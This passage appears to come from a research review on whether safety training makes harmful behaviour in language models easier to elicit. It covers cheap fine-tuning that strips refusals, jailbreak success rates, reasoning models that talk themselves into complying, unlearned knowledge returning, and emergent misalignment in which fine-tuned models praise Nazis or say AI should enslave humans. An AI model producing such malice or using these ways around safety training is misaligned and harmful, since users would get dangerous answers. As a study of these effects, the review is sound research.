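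The remedies have drawbacks and limits. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), filtering a general preference dataset by CHES score did worse than plain DPO. Keeping 90% of the pairs lowered one alignment score from 16.77 to 13.91, and keeping half lowered it to 11.93. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term is simpler, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that it largely suppresses the decline in preferred answers.

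### Did training lower the cost of harmful answers?

The refusal experiment comes closer than the toxicity study to showing that training against a behavior makes it easier to elicit. The training aimed only to increase refusals, but afterward the model complied with plain requests that it had previously refused. In the mixture model of good and bad sources of text, the training would raise the bad source's weight, which requires no hidden opposite persona or internal switch. A developer would notice the effect in ordinary tests of refusal rates after training.

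However, the models had already been through safety training, so the experiment compares more safety training with less. Llama still refused a third of the requests at the end, and a helpful-only version would probably have refused fewer. The result shows that a badly designed round of training can undo part of an earlier one, but not that harmful answers became easier to obtain than from a model never trained to refuse.

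In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with ORPO, a preference method whose loss includes a supervised fine-tuning term. They tried 2,000 jailbreak prompts on each model before and after training.

| Model | Jailbreak success, base model | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 18.8% |

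The trained models were much harder to jailbreak than the base models. Base models are an imperfect baseline because they follow instructions poorly, but that should have made the trained models look easier to jailbreak by comparison. Every model received the same prompts, so the result does not rule out an easier attack tailored to the trained models. It does suggest that preference training usually makes harmful answers harder to get when its loss also supports the preferred answer.

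## How much retraining brings the behavior back

Someone who can retrain a model doesn't need a jailbreak, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove its refusals. The number of examples or training steps required directly measures how hard the behavior is to elicit.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much retraining it took to bring harmful behavior back in OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Safety training had used thousands or millions of examples, but 100 or fewer harmful ones largely undid it in both models. The models also followed harmful instructions that weren't among the examples, so they hadn't just memorized a few answers.

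Another set of 10 examples, with no openly harmful text, also made both models comply with almost any harmful instruction. Training on popular datasets meant to make models more helpful, such as Alpaca and Dolly, weakened refusals too, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training while it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

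A model's size offers little protection against retraining. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one group that undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another that needed roughly 100 examples. Newer open models and defenses are not much more resistant. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed safeguards designed to survive retraining and found that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid them. INSEP, the defense that hides the refusal direction, also fails against retraining.

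All of this is strong evidence that safety training is easy to reverse. But a helpful-only model answers the same requests with no retraining, so safety training can't reduce the number of examples needed. By this measure, training against a behavior could make it easier to elicit only if a helpful-only model doesn't already show that behavior, as with open malice.

### Reasoning models that argue themselves out of refusing

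Training on harmless data can bring back more harmful answers than training on Alpaca or Dolly did. Many developers train a chat model further on mathematics or programming to turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights on 313 harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before the reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% afterward. The threshold for a harmful answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these rates may include some mild cases.

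In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model had generated its own justification for complying. It might identify a request to steal credit card data as a problem, then assume that the user was a security professional testing a store's defenses, although the request contained no such information. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. The model s1.1 did this after training on only 1,000 reasoning examples, in which the researchers found none of the usual justifications.

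When asked directly, the models still labeled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe. To test whether the excuses caused the compliance, the researchers stopped s1.1 at each excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. On average, the original excuses raised the model's score along a compliance direction by 3.1 and lowered its score for perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed these scores by −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Steering the model back toward perceived harmfulness after an excuse restored many of its refusals.

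Yong and Bach prevented the problem by adding just 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples and repeating the training from the original chat model. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was as good at mathematics and science as before. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse for complying in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway. A few dozen examples can therefore preserve refusals as well as remove them. This is hard to reconcile with Nardo's idea that models shift toward the bad character and can't easily return.

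### Resistance and rebound

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how the amount of training toward a behavior affects how fast that behavior can be reversed. They propose that language models are elastic, meaning that they show both resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior when developers try to change it. Rebound means that the further training has moved a model from that behavior, the faster it returns when trained in the opposite direction. If rebound is real, more safety training might make a model easier to retrain toward unsafe behavior.

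Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a word well needs few bits to encode it. The model has to compress three datasets together: a very large one, D₁, for pretraining, a smaller one, D₂, for safety training, and a very small one, D₃, for later retraining. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to the other two changes, and the smaller dataset is affected more:

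change for D₂ / change for D₁ ≈ C × |D₁| / |D₂|

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and C is a constant. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes about 1,000 × C times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem gives a reason to expect safety training to be fragile, but it doesn't predict rebound. It compares two datasets within one model, while testing for rebound requires comparing models with more and less safety training. When pretraining data dominates, the formulas in the proof imply that each retraining example changes the fit to the safety data by an amount that hardly depends on how much safety data there was. The theory also ignores the order of training and treats the model as if it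 had learned all three datasets at once.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving three successive versions of each model. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training back toward an earlier version produced a lower training loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This may not mean that the models change more readily in that direction, because the two directions used different target answers and the earlier versions may have written more predictable text.

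The rebound experiment comes closer to testing how the amount of training matters. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, then retrained each version on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favorable and unfavorable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers to questions in the other. Separate models scored the results.

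The versions with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster when the models were retrained on a small number of negative examples. The decline then slowed and leveled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the initial drop was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had seen more pretraining text.

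### Further to fall, or sooner to arrive?

A model whose safety score falls faster doesn't necessarily reach the bad behavior sooner. Suppose retraining lowers every model's safety score toward 10, and every 100 harmful examples halve the remaining gap. The table shows three models that differ only in their starting scores.

| Harmful examples | Much safety training | Some safety training | No safety training |
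|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 200 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 300 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 |

The model with the most safety training loses 40 points over the first 100 examples, while the model with none loses 10. The first model drops faster only because it starts from a higher score. It is still safer at every stage, and it takes 300 examples to fall to a score of 20, compared with 100 for the model with no safety training.

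*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains rebound as the result of a stronger restoring force on a model that training has moved further from its pretrained state. A spring stretched twice as far pulls back twice as hard, but once released, it takes at least as long to come within a centimeter of its resting position as a spring stretched half as far.

However, Ji and colleagues report that during negative training, the scores of models with more positive training not only fell faster but also ended up lower than those of models with less. A higher starting score can't explain the lower final score, so this result is evidence that more training toward a behavior can make the opposite behavior easier to elicit.

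The experiment doesn't establish that safety training makes harmful behavior easier to elicit than it was before. Even the least trained models had already seen 1,000 positive examples, and no model went straight from pretraining to negative examples. Such a model might have reached the harmful behavior sooner than any of the others.

The positive examples also taught the models how people write film reviews. A model trained on 10,000 favorable reviews has already learned the style, so it may need only a few unfavorable examples to start writing negative ones. A model trained on 1,000 may still be learning the style. Practice with the task could therefore make a model quicker to learn anything related to it. Training another group of models on the same number of neutral reviews would help separate the effect of this practice from the effect of training on favorable reviews in particular.

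Reversing the order of the two training stages for film reviews, with unfavorable reviews first and favorable ones second, produced the same pattern. Rebound therefore doesn't seem specific to training against bad behavior, and a model trained to be unpleasant would apparently rebound too.

### A dose test in an artificial language

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long models with different amounts of suppression take to return to a fixed level of the suppressed behavior, which the rebound experiment did not measure. They used an artificial language so they could know exactly what a model had learned. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, and further rules do the same to each new symbol until, after four rounds, there are 16. The model is shown only these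 16 symbols. With six possible rules for every symbol at each level, the language has about 11 trillion sequences.

The researchers pretrained a small model on this language and then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six rules. The model soon almost stopped using the three deleted rules, which had made up half of its output. But when the researchers replaced part of a sequence with an equivalent part that used a deleted rule, the model's internal representation stayed nearly the same. The model kept representing the two parts as equivalent for orders of magnitude longer than it kept using the deleted rules.

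Suppression and the loss of understanding have different causes. Fine-tuning consistently pushes the model away from the deleted rules, so after *t* steps at learning rate η it has moved a distance proportional to ηt. The understanding fades because of random variation between batches of training data. These random steps partly cancel out, so the distance grows only in proportion to η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make suppression take 3 times as long and the loss of understanding 9 times as long. Experiments at three learning rates matched this pattern.

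To test whether longer fine-tuning slows recovery, Luo and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in the fine-tuning and retrained each on the full language. They counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of the rules in use. At every level of the language, copies that had been fine-tuned for longer took more steps to recover. Recovery time started to rise while the model still understood the deleted rules, because further fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable.

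The model used the deleted rules without any retraining before suppression, but needed retraining to use them afterward, and more suppression meant more retraining. This is the opposite of what we would expect if suppression made the behavior easier to bring back.

A suppressed model that still understood the rules relearned the three upper, more complex levels of the language much faster than a new, untrained model learned them, although after the longest fine-tuning it was faster only at the top level. At the lowest level, where the rules are simple, the suppressed model was always slower than the new one because retraining first had to undo the suppression.

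The dose test used a single training run of a model with about 12.6 million weights. The fine-tuning also suppressed the rules only by leaving them out of the training data, whereas safety training shows the model harmful requests together with refusals. In a second experiment, the researchers pretrained a model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but at first even a little retraining on French brought it back immediately. After about step 100, when the model's representation of French had begun to decay, relearning became much harder.

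### Suppressed knowledge and knowledge never learned

Machine unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model without training a new one. The right comparison is a model that never saw the relevant text, and by that standard many methods only hide the knowledge. In an example from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), 30 training steps made a model forget the title of a book. After 15 steps of retraining, it still gave a wrong title, and after 30 steps it gave the right one.

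Retraining can also teach a model a fact again, so the fact's return doesn't prove that the model had kept it. Better tests leave the forgotten facts out of the retraining data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger in which retraining a model on some of the facts it had unlearned restored others that were not in the data. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) trained a model to forget a set of news articles, then gave it general instruction training to repair its ability to answer questions. The model's score for knowledge of the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1. The instruction data was unlikely to contain the news, so most of the recovered knowledge had probably stayed in the weights.

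Part of that gain may come from general improvement, since the model's score on an unrelated knowledge test also rose, from 33.2 to 40.8. *When Forgotten Facts Return* therefore proposes giving the same retraining to a model that never saw the facts, because any gain in that model is not recovered memory. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a similar standard, under which harmless retraining should not bring the facts back in a model trained without them.

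How easily forgotten knowledge can be recovered depends on both the method of attack and the method of unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), prompts, jailbreaks and examples in the context did not recover the forgotten knowledge from a version of the model Yi 6B, but retraining did. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), three common unlearning methods allowed rapid recovery and a new one slowed it, though a model retrained without the data still resisted recovery better. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recovery was less complete when the researchers had removed 30% to 50% of the knowledge than when they had removed 10%. This result goes against a simple version of rebound, although the study varied how much the model had to forget, not how long it trained to forget each fact.

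O'Brien and colleagues ran a larger version of the comparison with knowledge that was never learned. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out documents about biology that could be used in weapons. The strongest filter removed about 8% to 9% of documents, many of them harmless. They then measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using questions that were not dangerous themselves. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects.

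The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, when the experiment ended, so the number of steps needed to restore it fully is unknown. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

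| What happened to the knowledge | Retraining needed to bring it out |
|---|---|
| The model learned it and nobody suppressed it | None |
| The model learned it and later training suppressed it | Typically several hundred steps or fewer |
| The model never learned it | More than 10,000 steps in this experiment |

The ranking explains why safety training can look counterproductive. A suppressed model needs less retraining to produce the knowledge than a model that never had it, but the difference comes from what the suppressed model learned in pretraining, not from the suppression.

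One failed experiment does resemble the Waluigi effect. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the protection by fine-tuning models on false documents about the filtered subjects, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the true facts. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess the answers. If so, training against the knowledge made the models appear to know more of it without revealing any of it. The false documents also seemed to slow later relearning slightly.

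The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what filtering had removed from its training data. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defense withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. The models also had no instruction training, and most of the test questions were multiple-choice, which are easier to guess than open ones.

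### Adding toxic text to pretraining

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to filter out insults and hate speech, which developers might want to do if never learning something is the best protection. The researchers pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on the same amount of clean web text and added enough posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language, to make up between 0% and 25% of each version's data.

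The researchers expected the toxic text to give the models a clearer representation of toxicity. When a network has to represent more properties than it has dimensions, the directions that represent them overlap, and in a small artificial experiment the directions for rare properties overlapped more with others. Steering along an overlapping direction disturbs unrelated abilities. In OLMo, classifiers trained on the activations were better at recognizing toxic text when the model had been trained on 4chan text. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more attention heads yielded very accurate classifiers, and those heads are the most useful for steering.

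The table compares the model trained on clean text with the model trained on data that was 10% toxic. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary text.

| Steering away from toxicity | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
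| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model pretrained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model pretrained without it. With even weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model under strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. The benefit was greatest at about 10% toxic data and shrank beyond that. Toxic pretraining also reduced toxicity after DPO, from 38.86 with no toxic data to 27.45 with 10%, but after supervised fine-tuning the difference was less than 2 points.

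As with GPT-2's toxic neurons, the representation of toxicity came from pretraining, not safety training, and its quality depended on the pretraining data. The results also suggest that a clear direction for steering a model away from toxicity might make it equally easy to steer the model back. However, Li and colleagues measured only how well their methods removed toxicity.

Their jailbreak test, an automated search for adversarial prompts on 200 harmful requests, is partial evidence. Without steering, the search succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the model trained with toxic data. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with toxic data. The toxic data did not make the steered model easier to jailbreak, but the apparent improvement of 15 requests is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of results are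 independent, so chance could easily have produced it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for biology but may not for toxicity. Dangerous biology consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never reads those documents can't work the facts out. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any text. The researchers tested models that another group had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Developers therefore can't rely on keeping a model ignorant of such behavior and have to train against it.

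## Narrow fine-tuning that produces broad misalignment

When testing whether training against a behavior makes it easier to elicit, unprovoked malice is better evidence than dangerous answers, because models that simply follow instructions are rarely malicious toward users who ask harmless questions. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad work shows such malice across many unrelated subjects. Some readers took this as a sign that safety training leaves models easy to switch into the behavior it was meant to prevent.

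### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues extended an experiment they had first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the conversations mentioned the flaws. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before the fine-tuning, but afterward it did so for more than 80% of new coding requests.

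The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored user might try. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. With GPT-4.1, a later and stronger model, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

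Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. Training on the same insecure code produced almost none when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough either, and the researchers concluded that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. In the third control, a model trained to accept harmful requests did so but showed little of the broader misalignment, while the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

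Training data other than code can also produce the effect. The researchers instructed a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed the instruction from the resulting 14,927 examples. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. After training on these examples, GPT-4o showed misalignment, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

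### How reliable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. The model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original researchers picked those questions afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate in the original experiment was 6%. The replication also confirmed that the model still refuses harmful requests after training on insecure code. It refused 98.1% of a standard set, compared with 99.0% for the model trained on secure code.

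Open models were less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on secure and insecure code, had them complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only two models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, were clearly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both training runs. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, but some of the test sentences were about human safety, so the result partly reflects the trained behavior itself.

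*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the scoring threshold substantially shifts the measured rate of misalignment, even when the answers are identical. Small differences in measured misalignment between models are therefore weak evidence about what safety training does.

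### Why it looks like a switch

Fine-tuning on a few thousand flawed programs seemed to change the model's whole character, roughly as Nardo's conjecture predicts. *Paper Review*, a blog post on the experiment, explicitly makes this connection, arguing that if a personality is easy to flip, a small push could turn a dependable assistant into one that behaves badly everywhere.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, who supervised the original research, gave an explanation that needs no such switch. He noted that a well-behaved assistant is unlikely to hide a security flaw in a beginner's program, while a malicious one is much more likely to. Making the assistant slightly more malicious therefore makes the training examples more probable. The assistant could fit those examples by becoming malicious only when it writes code, but no training example discourages malice elsewhere.

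A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts by giving a malicious character a weight of one in a million, and that a good assistant hides a flaw in 1% of its programs while a malicious one does so in 50%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds in favor of the malicious character by 50, so after four of them the odds are about 6 to 1. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it and the odds would not change, which matches the result for code requested for a class. Real fine-tuning needs many more examples and doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

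As in the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, safety training could either raise or lower the number of examples needed. It might lower the malicious character's starting weight, which would raise the number, or make the good assistant's lapses rarer, which would reduce it. If a good assistant hid a flaw in only 0.1% of its programs, each example would multiply the odds by 500, and three examples would be enough.

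### Base models

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model for programming, on the same code. The base version answered every question with code, so they placed each question inside a template for a small web application. With this template, base models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, unlike those trained on secure code. The base models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers than the chat models did with the same template.

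Evans presented this as evidence against a Waluigi effect caused by RLHF. It shows that emergent misalignment can occur without safety training, but it is weaker evidence that safety training doesn't contribute, because the two versions can only be compared roughly. In this format, a malicious remark inside a program can count as either insecure code or broader misalignment, and Betley and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates. Qwen's pretraining text may also contain chatbot conversations, as may that of the base models in the earlier refusal tests.

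The models Schreiber and Goldstein tested include the base and chat versions of three models. For each training run, the table gives the alignment score after fine-tuning on secure code minus the score after fine-tuning on insecure code. A higher number means insecure code harmed alignment more.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671B) | 1.34 and 2.29 | 3.06 and 4.42 |
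| Qwen3 30B | 0.34 and 1.00 | 0.29 and 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 (one run) | 0.22 and 0.18 |

The pairs gave conflicting results. DeepSeek's chat version suffered about twice as much damage as its base version. Misalignment became statistically detectable soon after step 8 of 40 in both runs of the chat version, but only after step 36 in the one run of the base version where it appeared. This is some of the best evidence that a model's later training can make malice easier to elicit, as measured in training steps. For Qwen3 30B, only the base version showed a significant effect, and only in one run. Neither version of Llama showed a significant effect.

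Even the DeepSeek result doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat version had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A base model's completions may also be worse to begin with, so training on insecure code could lower their score less.

Across all their models, Schreiber and Goldstein found that those with higher initial alignment scores lost more when trained on insecure code (correlation −0.60). This resembles the rebound that Ji and colleagues reported. But the correlation shrank to −0.15, which could easily be chance, when Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted each model's score after training on secure code. Better-aligned models seem to lose more under any fine-tuning, and insecure code seems to add a similar amount of damage to each model.

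*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned each of four models on three narrow sets of bad advice. The models had different pretraining data, and one had seen more text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned and gave comparably extreme answers, so the extra text neither protected the model nor made its misalignment worse.

### OpenAI's helpful-only comparison

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4o, one with ordinary safety training and one helpful-only. For the helpful-only version, developers had removed refusals from the training data and rewarded the model for answering every request. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, paired them with correct or incorrect answers, and fine-tuned both versions on this data.

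Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any area, but not on correct ones, made models broadly misaligned on 44 test questions. This happened both with and without earlier safety training, which did not meaningfully increase or decrease the effect. If safety training had made malice much easier to elicit, the safety-trained version should have become clearly more misaligned than the other.

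They then ran a reinforcement learning experiment on o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. A grader rewarded inaccurate answers that the model produced itself, instead of the researchers showing it bad answers. They did this in four areas (insecure code, health, law and car maintenance) for a safety-trained version and a helpful-only version. Long training made the models incoherent, so the researchers evaluated the last checkpoint of each with less than 5% incoherent answers.

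Both the helpful-only and the safety-trained versions became misaligned, but the helpful-only version was substantially more so. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) likewise describes the effect as strongest in the helpful-only model. This is the opposite of what one would expect if safety training made malice easier to elicit.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because the model has to produce a bad answer before the grader can reward it. A safety-trained model may produce fewer bad answers and so have fewer chances to learn from them. In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers supply the bad answers, so models with and without safety training get the same number. If this explanation is right, safety training makes it harder to retrain a model to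 give bad answers through reinforcement learning, but makes little difference when the retraining is supervised.

A helpful-only model is not a perfectly neutral baseline, however. The helpful-only GPT-4o already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of those answers recommended suicide to users who had asked about ordinary problems. Wang and colleagues think that training it to answer every request had generalized badly. The helpful-only o3-mini might also have been misaligned already, in which case part of the difference between its two versions would come from that kind of training and not from the absence of safety training. The helpful-only o3-mini also still refused some kinds of requests, so the two versions differed less than one would expect from their names.

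The researchers also compared levels of misalignment at selected points in training, rather than the number of steps each version took to reach the same level. Even so, the two experiments are strong evidence against a large reduction in the effort needed to elicit malice by retraining, because both used the right kind of baseline and neither found one. They are weaker evidence against a small reduction, and they didn't test eliciting malice with prompts or steering. All the models came from one company.

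### How small a change is enough

Fine-tuning only a small part of a model can produce the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports instead of insecure code. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. The effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion weights, and a rank-1 correction to a single weight matrix could produce it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such a correction has only 8,192 trainable numbers.

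Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) then looked for a shared cause inside the models and found that separate training runs had converged on much the same misalignment direction. They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it to the original chat model made that model misaligned, and ablating it made many misaligned models better behaved, including models fine-tuned on other data.

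Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a similar convergence in the attention heads of Qwen2.5 3B. They fine-tuned three copies of the chat model on the medical, financial and sports data and ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far each head moved the activations toward misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original chat model.

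| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Each rate comes from only nine questions with 16 answers each, but the top heads did better than random heads in every copy. The remaining misalignment must depend on other parts of the model.

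These results support the idea of a compact control for malice, but they don't show where it came from. Every copy started from the same chat model, so the copies could have converged on something learned in either pretraining or safety training. Wang and colleagues found a feature for a toxic character using a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model's activations, which suggests that the control came from pretraining.

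Larger changes are sometimes more effective. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that raising the rank of the correction from 1 to 64 in Qwen2.5 32B lowered the share of misaligned answers in coherent prose from 15.8% to 3.1%. The pattern did not hold for smaller Qwen models. By contrast, Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found that misalignment rose with rank in Gemma 3 4B.

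Reversing the misalignment can also take little training. OpenAI's researchers took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and removed its misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein detected no misalignment in DeepSeek V3.1 after training it on 1,024 examples of insecure code, so removing misalignment is not obviously harder than producing it. This is further evidence against Nardo's absorbing-state claim.

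The speed of recovery may be partly an illusion, though. *An Emergent Mirage* found that the rapid recoveries it observed came largely from differences in answer length between the datasets. After the researchers equalized the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also reports that misbehavior can return after common remedies when the model encounters a cue from training.

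### Why models learn the broad solution

A model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming malicious in general. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues produced this kind of narrow misalignment by adding a KL penalty, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes their explanation that models usually learn the broad solution because it reaches a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

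A rank-1 correction illustrates why the broad solution might be easier. The correction adds (*a·x*)*b* to a layer's output, where *x* is the layer's input, *b* is the direction of the push and *a·x* sets its strength. Suppose the input for every user question contains a shared part of length 3, and medical questions add a perpendicular part of length 1. Training on medical questions moves *a* toward the sum of the two parts. If *a* equals that sum, medical questions get a push of 3² + 1² = 10 and other questions get 9, so the bad behavior spreads to other questions almost as strongly.

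A narrow solution would have to ignore the shared part and use only the medical part. To give medical questions the same push of 10, *a* would need a length of 10, compared with √10 (about 3.2) for the broad solution. The narrow solution is therefore possible, but it requires a larger change to the weights, and nothing in the training data favors it. A penalty for changing the answers to other questions would favor the narrow solution.

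In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this explanation. Fine-tuning moved the activations on training and test questions in similar directions, and the directions were more similar when the activations had overlapped before fine-tuning. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping one would lead to a narrower solution. None produced a meaningfully better-behaved model at the same training loss.

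*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that fine-tuning erodes safety training, so the model's earlier behavior returns. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned models and their pretrained versions on each question. On the two larger sets of questions, the average correlation between the scores was only about 0.3, and the models' typical scores usually differed from those of their pretrained versions. The misaligned models had therefore not simply returned to their pretrained behavior. Losing safety training also can't explain why base and helpful-only models become malicious, since they have little or none to lose.

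The explanation that the broad solution is easier applies whether or not a model has had safety training. The broad direction influences the model's predictions on pretraining text, which suggests that it was useful before safety training and is evidence against safety training having created it. Safety training may still have strengthened the direction or made it easier to reach. Comparing the narrow and broad solutions again in a base model and a helpful-only model would help to settle whether it did.

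## Persona features inside the model

If safety training built the feature behind emergent misalignment, the base model shouldn't contain it. To investigate this, researchers have identified which features grow stronger during fine-tuning that causes this misalignment and what kind of text activates them. Several are persona features, which represent a type of character such as a villain.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

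Wang and colleagues analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation *h* as a sum of features, or latents:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

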